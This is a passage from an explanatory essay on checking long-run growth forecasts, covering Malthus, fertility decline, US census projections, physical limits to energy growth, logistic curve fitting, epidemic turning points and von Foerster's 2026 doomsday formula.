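English parish registers support the mechanism as well as the outcome. In *The Population History of England* (1981), E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed births, marriages and deaths from 1541 onwards. They found that the English married more readily when real wages rose, though after some delay, and that deaths followed wages only weakly. In England, then, the preventive check was the main limit on population growth. But the pattern was already breaking down when Malthus described it. The population of England and Wales doubled between 1801 and 1851 without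 wages falling back to their old level.

In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that population growth often leads farmers to change their methods, whereas Malthus treated new methods as arising independently and allowing population to grow. Where land is abundant, farmers clear a patch of forest, crop it for a year or two and leave it for twenty or more to recover. As their numbers grow, they return to each patch sooner, and must then weed, plough and manure to keep it fertile. Eventually they crop the same field every year, or several times a year. They usually know these methods long before they adopt them, but wait because the extra food takes so much extra work.

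If Boserup is right, the food supply depends partly on population, so a forecaster cannot estimate the two separately as Malthus did. But it does not follow from her argument that yields will keep pace with population. She thought intensive farming often produces less food per hour of work, so a growing village might feed itself and still be worse off. That fits the flat incomes in Ashraf and Galor's data.

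### What happened to food

The 225 years in Malthus's projection ended in 2023. World population was about one billion when he wrote, and *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts it at 8.2 billion in 2024. Population therefore grew about eightfold, compared with 512-fold in his projection for unchecked growth. He projected that food output, growing in equal steps, would rise tenfold. Actual output must have risen at least eightfold to support the larger population, and perhaps tenfold or more, because people eat better on average than they did in 1798.

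The agreement is partly luck, because output did not grow in equal steps. By 1898 Malthus's rule allowed food for five billion people, but the world had only about 1.6 billion. Output growth then accelerated, and the arithmetical ratio failed as an upper limit. Between 1974 and 1999 the world's population rose from four billion to six billion while food per head also rose, so farmers added at least twice as much food in 25 years as Malthus had thought anyone could suppose.

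Malthus's forecast failed mainly because farmers found ways to get more from each field. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations puts the world's cereal harvest at about 0.88 billion tonnes in 1961 and 3.06 billion in 2022, from an area that grew by less than a fifth. The gain came partly from new crop varieties and irrigation, and partly from nitrogen fertilizer, which manufacturers make from air and natural gas. The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil estimated around 2000 that about two-fifths of humanity depended on this fertilizer for its food. Malthus had reasoned from "the qualities of land", but much of the increase came from fertilizer, whose supply does not depend on land.

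Still, equal steps describe recent decades fairly well. Between 1961 and 2022 the cereal harvest grew by an average of 36 million tonnes a year, or almost exactly one 1961 harvest every 25 years. That gain was 4% of the harvest in 1961 but little more than 1% in 2022. If population had doubled every 25 years from 1961, there would have been nearly 17 billion people by 2022, with about a third less grain each than in 1961. The misery Malthus described therefore receded partly because farming improved and partly because population growth fell far below his rate.

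### What happened to births

In Malthus's model, people who become better off have more surviving children until they are poor again. Over the past two centuries, however, richer societies have come to have fewer children. In this change, which demographers call the demographic transition, deaths fall first, above all among infants and children, while births stay high, so population grows very quickly. Births later fall too, and growth slows, stops and may reverse.

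Women worldwide had more than five children each on average in the 1960s, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The United Nations puts the average at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself. Population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, including Germany and Japan, and hunger did not cause those peaks.

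People are choosing to have fewer children, which resembles Malthus's preventive check, except that his check relaxes when times are good and this one has not. If births fall as income rises, nothing in the model pulls income back down to y\*. The 1798 essay set out to refute the radical philosopher William Godwin's hopes for a perfected society. Godwin eventually published a long reply, *Of Population*, in which he was more optimistic than Malthus that people could limit their own numbers, and the evidence now favors him on that point.

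The opposite of Malthus's rule, that higher incomes lead to fewer births, is also too simple. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) find that countries began their fertility declines at very different levels of income, especially in the late twentieth century, and that later transitions went much faster than earlier ones. Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick fitted a model to 236 countries and territories and similarly found that the recent decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). None of the usual explanations accounts for the pattern, so they conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easy. According to their figures in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first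 time*, Thailand had 0.87 births per woman in 2025, Colombia 1.01 and Mexico 1.51.

Nobody has a settled account of what drives the growth rate of the human population, which makes long projections less reliable. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* reports that budget cuts have pushed the next revision into 2027, so these projections are still the latest. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think the population will peak at nine billion in about 2056. Much of the disagreement is over behavior. The United Nations assumes that fertility will recover slightly where women have fewer than two children on average, and it has lowered its figure for 2100 from 11.21 billion in the 2015 revision to 10.18 billion in the 2024 revision, Qazinform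 notes.

The fall in fertility can't be extrapolated indefinitely either. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the average country has been losing about 0.062 births per woman each year. At that pace, a country at 2.19 births per woman, their estimate for the world in 2026, would have no births in about 35 years. The decline shows no sign of leveling off, as they note, but it has to level off somewhere above zero.

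Population is much easier to forecast over a few decades, because most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born, and so have nearly all their mothers. In 1984 the United Nations projected when world population would reach eight billion, 38 years ahead, to within a few months, according to [Re]Group. The same inertia makes a change in how many children people have slow to show in the total population. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to how young today's population is. Women may already be having too few children to replace themselves, but world population is still growing by 0.83% a year, by the figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), and would double in 84 years at that rate.

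### The American case

Malthus drew his first ratio from the United States, which also offers the longest test of it. The first American census counted 3.93 million people in 1790. The table doubles that number every 25 years and compares it with the actual population, using census counts where available and official estimates for other years.

| Year | Doubling every 25 years (millions) | Actual population (millions) |
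|---:|---:|---:|
| 1790 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1815 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| 1840 | 15.7 | 17.1 |
| 1865 | 31.4 | 35.7 |
| 1890 | 62.9 | 63.0 |
| 1915 | 126 | 101 |
| 1940 | 251 | 132 |
| 1965 | 503 | 194 |
| 1990 | 1,006 | 249 |
| 2015 | 2,012 | 321 |

The projection was within a quarter of one per cent of the census after a century, but more than six times too high after 225 years. Growth had already slowed by 1890, though a forecaster at the time might have thought the rule confirmed. Doubling every 25 years requires the population to grow by 32% each decade, and in the 1880s it grew by about 25%. The projection matched the 1890 census because growth had been faster than the rule before the Civil War and slower afterwards.

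American population growth depended on farmland, a large number of births per woman, low mortality and immigration. To see the slowdown coming, one has to check whether land and immigration were growing as fast as the population, and whether rates such as births per woman were at least holding steady. Population rose sixteenfold between 1790 and 1890. The country's area grew from about 0.9 million square miles to about 3 million through purchase, war and the dispossession of Native Americans, and by 1890 little of the continent remained to take. Births per woman were falling. The economic historian Michael Haines estimates that white women had about seven children each in 1800, five in 1860 and fewer than four in 1890. Some 15 million immigrants arrived between 1820 and 1890 and offset part of this decline, but immigration would have had to keep rising to continue doing so.

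Growth can also change the behavior that drives it, as it did in America. As an area filled up, farmland became more expensive, and the economist Richard Easterlin argued that farmers who hoped to set up each child on a farm responded by having fewer children. Growth also increased the share of Americans living in towns and cities, from about 5% in 1790 to 35% in 1890. Franklin had observed in his 1751 essay that many people in cities delay marrying, so the essay already contained one reason why the doubling he predicted would not last.

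President Abraham Lincoln asked only some of these questions when he projected the US population in his annual message to Congress in December 1862. He wanted the government to borrow money to compensate slaveholders for emancipation, and argued that population growth would make the debt easier to repay. The population had grown by an average of 34.6% a decade since 1790. Lincoln applied that rate to the 31.4 million people counted in 1860 and projected a population of 251,680,914 for 1930. The 1930 census counted about 123 million.

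Lincoln did consider whether there was room. He said that Europe had 73⅓ people to the square mile, and that the United States could match it by about 1925 with 217 million. He was right that there was enough land, since the country still had only about 41 people to the square mile in 1930. But he assumed that Americans would keep having children and receiving immigrants at the old rate. By 1930 women were having about two and a half children each, and Congress had passed laws in 1921 and 1924 that sharply restricted immigration.

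## Date the physical limit

Lincoln put a date on one limit when he worked out how soon Americans would live as densely as Europeans. The third check does the same for every limit that might apply, using only the present amount x0, the growth rate r and the ceiling K.

### The time left before a ceiling

A quantity growing exponentially reaches its ceiling when x0·e^(rt) = K. Dividing by x0 and taking logarithms gives the time left:

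t = ln(K/x0) / r.

Doubling the ceiling increases t, the time left before growth reaches it, by ln 2 / r, which is one doubling time. The growth rate r matters far more because t is inversely proportional to it. For example, a quantity growing at 2.3% a year would take about 300 years to reach a ceiling a thousand times its present level. Doubling the ceiling would add 30 years, while halving the growth rate would add 300. A rough estimate of the ceiling is therefore often good enough, but the growth rate needs a more precise one.

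Some ceilings apply to the total amount people ever use, not to the amount they use each year. If they start by using D a year from a stock R, the stock runs out after

t = ln(1 + rR/D) / r.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply this to deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors might one day burn. They estimate that the oceans hold 15.8 trillion exajoules of it, and that the world now uses 633 exajoules of energy a year. At that rate the deuterium would last 25 billion years, more than five times the age of the Earth. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would last about 680 years.

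### Sunlight and waste heat

The physicist Tom Murphy made the best-known calculation of this kind in a blog post, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650, but Murphy used 2.3% for convenience, because it gives tenfold growth every century. He estimated that covering all the world's land with 20% efficient solar panels would supply about 7,000 terawatts, or 600 times his estimate of world consumption. At 2.3% growth, demand would reach that limit in about 275 years. Perfectly efficient panels would supply five times as much power but delay the limit by only 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add another 55.

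Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), repeats the calculation starting from 18 terawatts. The Earth receives about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight, 9,600 times as much, so energy use growing at 2.3% a year would match it after ln(9,600)/0.023, or about 400, years. Energy use would equal the Sun's entire output after about 1,300 years, and that of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years later. Murphy points out that this last step is impossible, since even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula gives about 1,800 years before the speed of light would end 2.3% annual growth. By then, a civilization collecting starlight from a sphere of space would need a sphere with a radius of 130 light-years, and the sphere's edge would have to move faster than light for growth to continue at that rate.

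Nuclear fusion would avoid the limit on sunlight but not the limit on heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If H is the heat people add and S the sunlight the Earth absorbs, the temperature becomes approximately

T = T0·(1 + H/S)^(1/4),

where T0 is the present 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Murphy finds that at 2.3% growth the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

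Life would be in trouble well before that. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses two lower thresholds: rapid warming of about 6°C, which might be enough to collapse biodiversity, and warming of about 42°C, which could cause the planet to start losing its water. If energy use grew 2.3% a year from 18 terawatts, the paper's formula implies that we would reach the first threshold in about 280 years and the second in about 370. Solar power adds much less heat than fusion, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. A world running on fusion would therefore reach the heat limit sooner than one running on sunlight, which could keep growing until it ran short of sunlight.

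These dates depend heavily on the growth rate. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that at the then-current rate of growth, the heat people produce would rival the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years. That implies growth of about 5% a year. Murphy's date is twice as far away mainly because energy use has grown more slowly since then. Murphy presents his date as an illustration of how absurd blind extrapolation is, not as a forecast, and notes that growth in energy use has been weakening for fifty years.

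The formula also gives a wrong answer if x0 and r describe different things. Nachtrieb and Smith report that AI's electricity use has grown by 15% a year over the last five years. They apply this rate to the world's total energy use and calculate that the Earth would boil in 67 years. But AI used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.6 exajoules. At 15% a year, its use would take about 40 years to reach the 633 exajoules they start from. That puts the date more than a century away, assuming that a growth rate seen for five years lasts that long.

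### The cosmic limit on computation

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman derive a limit on computing that no technology could exceed. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant matter eventually moves out of reach. Even if a civilization sent out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into energy and beam it home, it could collect only about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. The minimum energy needed to process a bit depends on temperature, and an accelerating universe never cools below a certain temperature. Dividing the available energy by the minimum energy per bit at that temperature gives at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the whole future.

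Krauss and Starkman use this to date the end of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. The ceiling is about 400 doublings above a single bit, so they conclude that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years. The time left is shorter because computers have already used up many of those doublings. If they have processed 10^30 bits so far, about 150 of the 600 years are gone.

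The calculation seems sound if the acceleration continues as expected, but it is no use for forecasting chips. Lloyd writes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and there is no guarantee that anyone will reach the physical limits. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) gives a much nearer limit. According to the paper, Moore's law has probably run its course because transistors are now too small to insulate properly. This limit is more relevant than the cosmic one but also easier to work around, and chipmakers have continued to add transistors despite it, partly by joining several chips in one package.

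### Whether value can grow without more energy

A limit on energy use does not necessarily limit economic growth. Economic output is the sum of quantities multiplied by prices, so it can grow if people pay more for goods that take no more energy to make. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) makes this argument by splitting the growth rate of energy use into population growth, plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. From 1965 to 2020 these were 1.54%, 1.73% and 1.20% a year, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If population and energy use both stopped growing, income per person could still rise by 1.2% a year for as long as output per unit of energy kept improving at that pace.

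Murphy doubts that economic output can keep growing without more energy. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. At 1% a year, a threefold improvement would take only 110 years. Abbot and Malani call this argument a category error, because output is not a physical quantity. A new pill that prevents dementia, for example, would add enormous value and need almost no extra energy. They seem to be right on this point, since the physical limit on how much light a watt can produce doesn't limit how much people will pay for what they do with that light.

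Murphy's other argument is about prices. If food, energy and materials make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing, and the economy keeps growing at 2.3%, they will make up 5% of it after a century and 0.5% after two. Murphy says they would then be "essentially free", which he considers absurd for things that everyone needs and nobody can produce more of. One rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He therefore expects their share to stop falling at some point, and economic growth to stop with it. If the share can't fall below a quarter, for example, the economy can only double, which takes about 30 years.

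This argument confuses the physical share at the original prices, which falls to 5%, with the share at current prices, which are what people pay. If the supply of physical goods is fixed while everything else becomes more plentiful, physical goods will tend to become relatively more expensive, so people might go on spending half their income on them. Real output would still grow, because the other half of the economy would. If that half grew by 2.3% a year, the whole would grow by about 1.15%.

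Land is an almost fixed resource. According to Abbot and Malani, land in use grew by 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land grew by 3.85% a year. The world economy therefore grew more than eightfold on about 4% more land, and land did not become free. This contradicts Murphy's claim that growth on a fixed resource would make the resource almost free.

However, the example doesn't show that an economy can grow when all its physical inputs are fixed. Farmers and builders made up for the shortage of land partly by using more fertilizer, steel and energy. Economists have argued about such substitution for decades. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* quotes Robert Solow's remark that the world "can in effect get along without natural resources", which he meant to apply only if other inputs can easily replace them. The paper argues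 instead that no economy can produce anything without energy and matter from its surroundings. In its model, the speed at which nature regenerates limits growth.

Nobody can confidently date the end of economic growth from these arguments. Abbot and Malani try, using a model in which new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In the model, waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable in under a century, after more than a thousand years, or never, depending on how much harder ideas become to find. The range is wide because the model keeps output growing at its historical rate and uses energy to make up for any shortfall in productivity. Energy accounts for only about 2% of output, so replacing a tenth of a percentage point of lost productivity growth takes about five percentage points of extra energy growth. Real firms would accept slower growth long before they bought that much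 energy, so the earliest dates are not credible as forecasts.

*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) models an economy that slows as waste heat raises temperatures. In the model, output can eventually grow only as fast as the heat released per unit of output falls. If heat per unit of output falls by 0.4% a year, the paper's estimate of the recent trend, waste heat reduces output per person by less than 1% in 2100, 19% in 2200 and 98% in 2500. If it falls by 2% a year, there is no loss. The model leaves out how people would respond, and they would presumably invest heavily in reducing waste heat well before 2500.

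### Several world economies per atom

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to find a limit on economic value itself. After 8,200 more years of 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, while the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Even fewer atoms would be available in practice, because nobody could reach most of the galaxy within 8,200 years.

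Some readers objected that creativity could increase the quality of life without using more matter. Karnofsky (2021), in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, grants that it is conceivable that people might discover an experience they value 10^71 times as much as everything the world now produces in a year. But someone who valued it that highly, and did not mind risk, would accept almost certain death for one chance in 10^71 of having it.

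He then tries a more generous ceiling, supposing that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's annual output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who spends the entire year having such seconds. By his calculation, 2% growth would reach even this level in 9,150 years. He overstates the number of seconds in a year by a factor of ten, but correcting the mistake makes the date only about 116 years earlier.

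Karnofsky says this is not a proof of impossibility, and his argument depends on what growth means. Statisticians measure growth by comparing one year with the next, so they could record 2% every year for 8,200 years without anyone judging the final year's goods to be 10^70 times as valuable as today's. Karnofsky assumes the goods really would be that much more valuable. On that assumption, 2% growth for so long looks extremely unlikely, and a trend only a couple of centuries old is little reason to expect it.

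### Take the earliest date

The third check is to list every limit that might apply, date each one, and look for the earliest that people can't get around. The table does this for world energy use, starting from Murphy's 18 terawatts.

| Candidate limit | Multiple of present use | Years left at 2.3% growth | Years left at 1% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solar panels of 20% efficiency cover all land | 390 | 260 | 600 |
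| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6°C | 580 | 280 | 640 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42°C | 4,900 | 370 | 850 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 9,600 | 400 | 920 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 12,000 | 410 | 950 |
| Fusion uses up the oceans' deuterium | (a stock) | 880 | 1,950 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 2.1 × 10^13 | 1,330 | 3,080 |

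Better solar panels or a switch to fusion would remove the earliest limit. The heat limits are harder to avoid, although Abbot and Malani note that industry could move into space. A world running on fusion would overheat about 600 years before it used up the deuterium in the oceans.

The list should also include causes of growth that may fade before any physical limit applies. Abbot and Malani attribute 1.54 percentage points of the annual growth in energy use to population growth. Once population peaks, which the United Nations expects in the mid-2080s, energy use would grow by only about 0.5% a year if income and efficiency continued to grow at their old rates. That slowdown would come about two centuries before the first heat limit in the table. Lincoln's projection similarly failed because growth slowed long before the land filled up.

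A physical limit centuries away is enough to reject a projection that runs past it, but it barely constrains the next ten years. At 2.3% growth, energy use would rise by about 26% in a decade and still be less than one seven-thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. It could also stay flat, or double, without coming near the limit. Reaching the limit within ten years would require energy use to multiply by two and a half every year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly accepts that physics will eventually stop economic growth, but finds no plausible way for fundamental limits to block very rapid growth early in this century. Karnofsky, in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, reports that readers often respond to his argument with something like "call me in a few thousand years", which is a reasonable response from someone planning the next decade.

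Ignoring a distant physical limit is less reasonable when growth is very fast. A quantity that doubles every six months reaches a ceiling a million times its present level in ten years. Misjudging that ceiling by a factor of ten changes the date by only about 20 months.

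## Compare other curves that fit the same data

The fourth check is to fit several curves to the same data and see how soon their predictions diverge. The dates in the energy table assume that growth stays exponential until it meets a limit, but growth usually slows earlier, and data that fit an exponential may fit a slowing curve just as well. The statistician George Udny Yule complained in 1925 that Malthus had shown only that a population can't keep doubling, and that his argument "gives us no information" about what the population does instead. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints Yule's remarks alongside the papers that first offered an answer.

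### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve comes from assuming that the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling K a quantity N has already used up:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at the rate r. When N reaches K, growth stops. The solution is

N = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t0))),

where t0 is the date of the inflection point, at which N is half of K.

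Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve almost coincides with the pure exponential E = K·e^(r(t − t0)). Dividing the logistic by this matching exponential gives

N/E = 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t0))) = 1 − N/K.

The logistic therefore falls below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction N/K. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling and 10% at 10% of the ceiling, which is within the error of many epidemic counts and old censuses. The exponential doesn't determine the ceiling, because making K ten times higher and the inflection point later by ln 10/r leaves E unchanged.

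The table shows a quantity that starts at about 1 and at first doubles every year, under two ceilings ten times apart.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 985 |

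In year 6, the two logistic curves differ by about 5%. Ten years later they differ by a factor of nearly nine.

Real forecasters have a harder task than this, because they have to estimate r from the same data. An exponential that grows by 98% a year instead of 100% passes within 2% of the lower curve's yearly values from year 0 to year 6. A forecaster would need measurements accurate to about 1% to detect the ceiling of 1,000 by year 6.

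Yule pointed out that on a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, in a straight line when plotted against N. The line crosses zero at the ceiling. For an exponential the same plot is flat, and for hyperbolic growth it rises. Plotting the growth rate helps a little because it shows a slowdown earlier than the totals do, but it also magnifies errors. If two yearly counts are each wrong by 1%, the growth rate between them may be wrong by two percentage points.

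### Ceilings for Belgium and the United States

Pierre-François Verhulst, who named the logistic curve, admitted that infinitely many hypotheses about how growth slows were possible, and he chose the simplest. *The origins and development of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) reports that, to find K, r and t0 from very little data, he made the curve pass exactly through Belgium's population in 1815, 1830 and 1845, which gave a ceiling of 6.6 million. The same method gave a ceiling of 40 million for France. By 2003, Belgium had 10.2 million people and France had 58.7 million.

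In 1847, Verhulst changed the term that slows growth and raised his ceiling for Belgium's population to about 9.5 million. The University of St Andrews gives 9.4 million and notes that Belgium had 9.58 million people by 1967. Later in the 19th century, Camille Peney repeated the estimate with newer figures and got 13.7 million, which Belgium has not reached. A curve with three constants can pass through almost any three points of steady growth, so the perfect fit was no evidence that Verhulst had the right curve or ceiling.

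The biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed rediscovered the logistic in 1920, without knowing of Verhulst, and fitted it to the population of the United States. Their curve passed exactly through the census counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910, and came within about 3% of the ten counts in between. The curve had a ceiling of 197 million people.

The forecast did well for twenty years. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, report that it was 1.6% too high in 1920, 0.3% too low in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. They fitted a new curve to all the counts up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The baby boom followed, and the population passed both ceilings between 1960, when it was 179 million, and 1970, when it was 203 million, by the census figures in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*. In 2000 it was 281 million,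 compared with 185 million on the 1920 curve and 174 million on the 1940 curve.

The logistic was still a much better forecast than the exponential. Doubling every 25 years from 1790 gives 1.3 billion Americans in 2000, nearly five times too many, whereas the 1920 curve was about a third too low. Pearl and Reed were right that growth would slow, but wrong to think they could determine from census data the population at which it would stop.

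The algebra shows how little the censuses could tell them. If a, b and c are three counts at equal intervals, the logistic through them has the ceiling

K = b(ab + bc − 2ac)/(b² − ac).

For an exponential, b² equals ac and the denominator is zero. When growth is nearly exponential, the denominator is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in any count causes a large error in K. The table applies the formula to American counts thirty years apart.

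| Counts used | Ceiling (millions, approximate) |
|---|---:|
| 1790, 1820, 1850 | 430 |
| 1800, 1830, 1860 | none |
| 1810, 1840, 1870 | 1,250 |
| 1830, 1860, 1890 | 134 |
| 1850, 1880, 1910 | 198 |
| 1880, 1910, 1940 | 174 |
| 1910, 1940, 1970 | none |
| 1940, 1970, 2000 | 470 |

"None" means that the growth rate rose from the first thirty years to the next thirty, which cannot happen on a logistic curve. The formula then returns a negative K, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. For the counts ending in 1860, that date falls in the late 1980s.

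The 1870 row depends on a correction to that year's census. Pearl and Reed used the original count of 38.6 million, but officials later raised it to 39.8 million to account for people missed in the South. The original count gives a ceiling of about 310 million, and the 3% revision to this one census quadruples it.

Pearl and his colleagues said that a population would stay on its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of its growth. If one occurred, they would fit a new curve. This condition takes away most of the ceiling's value as a forecast. The ceiling of 197 million depended on the farming methods, family sizes and immigration of the years up to 1910, and nobody could tell from the curve how long those would last. Yule had suggested that a country might move from one logistic cycle to another, for instance when an agricultural country starts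 to develop industries. Something like this probably happened to Verhulst's Belgium.

### Epidemics

Epidemics have a well-understood mechanism, daily data and a known ceiling, since an infection eventually runs out of people to infect. Even so, *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) argues that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it happens.

Their model divides people into those who can catch the disease, those in confinement, those infected, and those who have recovered or died. During a lockdown, people enter confinement at one daily rate, and those who have essential jobs or break the rules leave it at another. Growth in infections slows as confinement takes hold. If the share of people outside confinement ends up below a threshold, infections then peak and decline. Otherwise, they settle into slower exponential growth. The curve bends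 in both cases, so the bend is not evidence that a peak is coming.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's official figures up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools closed. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. They estimated a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak. Infections did peak around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so we can't tell from the outcome whether 26% was a good estimate.

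The result is sensitive to the rate at which people leave confinement. With the median values from the Spanish fit, 6.2% of people at liberty enter confinement each day and 0.7% of those confined leave it. Infections at first double every 1.7 days. Under lockdown the doubling time lengthens to about 31 days, but infections do not peak until the disease runs short of people to infect. If only 0.3% left confinement each day, infections would peak and decline. After 18 days of lockdown, infections in the two cases differ by only about 6%, so it is hard to tell the cases apart from early counts.

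Better data would not remove the problem. Castro and colleagues generated an error-free series from the model, using parameter values for which lockdown fails to stop the epidemic, then fitted the model to its growing phase. The fit still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed, and a wide range of possible trajectories. Adding days of data did not always narrow the range. Even three weeks after Spain's real peak, estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

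Other outbreaks have followed a similar pattern. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of the SARS epidemic in Toronto, found that its method could detect turning points only five to ten days after they occurred. For the second wave, data up to 25 May 2003 gave an estimated total of 223 cases (range 200 to 247). Four days later the estimate was 271, and by early June it had settled at about 249, just outside the first range. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, likewise found that estimates of the final size converged only once the data ran slightly past the turning point.

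The Zika study also suggests getting around this difficulty with evidence from outside the case counts. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and in the areas studied their numbers drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. Fixing this approximate date made the estimates of final size much more stable. Castro and colleagues are persuasive about the limits of a fitted curve on its own, but their result doesn't rule out narrowing the forecast with independent evidence about the cause of the slowdown.

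### A population formula that reached infinity in 2026

A forecaster who considers only exponential and logistic curves assumes that the growth rate will stay the same or fall. But for most of history, the growth rate of the human population rose. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) calculates that if the slow exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE had continued, there would be about 200 million people today, a fortieth of the actual number.

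Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, offered an explanation for the acceleration. Animals in a crowded space mostly compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, as in a logistic curve. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment, and its growth rate might rise with its size. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to the population:

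dN/dt = cN².

Dividing by N² shows that 1/N falls by the constant amount c each year. It must therefore reach zero on some date ts, when N becomes infinite:

N = 1/(c(ts − t)).

The growth rate at any time is 1/(ts − t), and each doubling takes half the time remaining until ts. A population 200 years from ts doubles in 100 years, then in 50, then in 25.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a slightly more general formula by least squares:

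N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.990.

The curve typically deviated from the estimates by about 7%, which is small for figures covering two thousand years. The .87 in 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November, a Friday in 2026 and von Foerster's birthday. The precision was a joke, since the paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way. The paper concludes that people will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

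The table compares the formula with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was at or above what the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's list of papers on the subject includes a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms makes the same observation about 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. Soon afterwards, the population fell below the prediction for good. When the date arrived, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to TVovermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm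 Earth By 2026*. That figure agrees with extending the United Nations' 2024 estimate at the current growth rate.

The growth rate showed the formula failing earlier than the population total did. The formula implied growth of about 1.7% a year in 1970, 2.1% in 1980 and 2.5% in 1987. Actual growth was about 2% in 1970 and about 1.8% in both later years. The rate fell below the formula during the 1970s, but the population was already above it and stayed there until the early 1990s. Umpleby's title was therefore accurate about the total, even though the growth rate had by then been behind schedule for about a decade.

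As the paper's date approached, Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, attributed the failure to what amounts to the demographic transition. Growth had sped up because more children survived, not because parents were having more of them, and it slowed as families became smaller. This is a better explanation than a shortage of space or food. Deaths can't fall below zero, so once most children survive, growth can accelerate further only if births rise.

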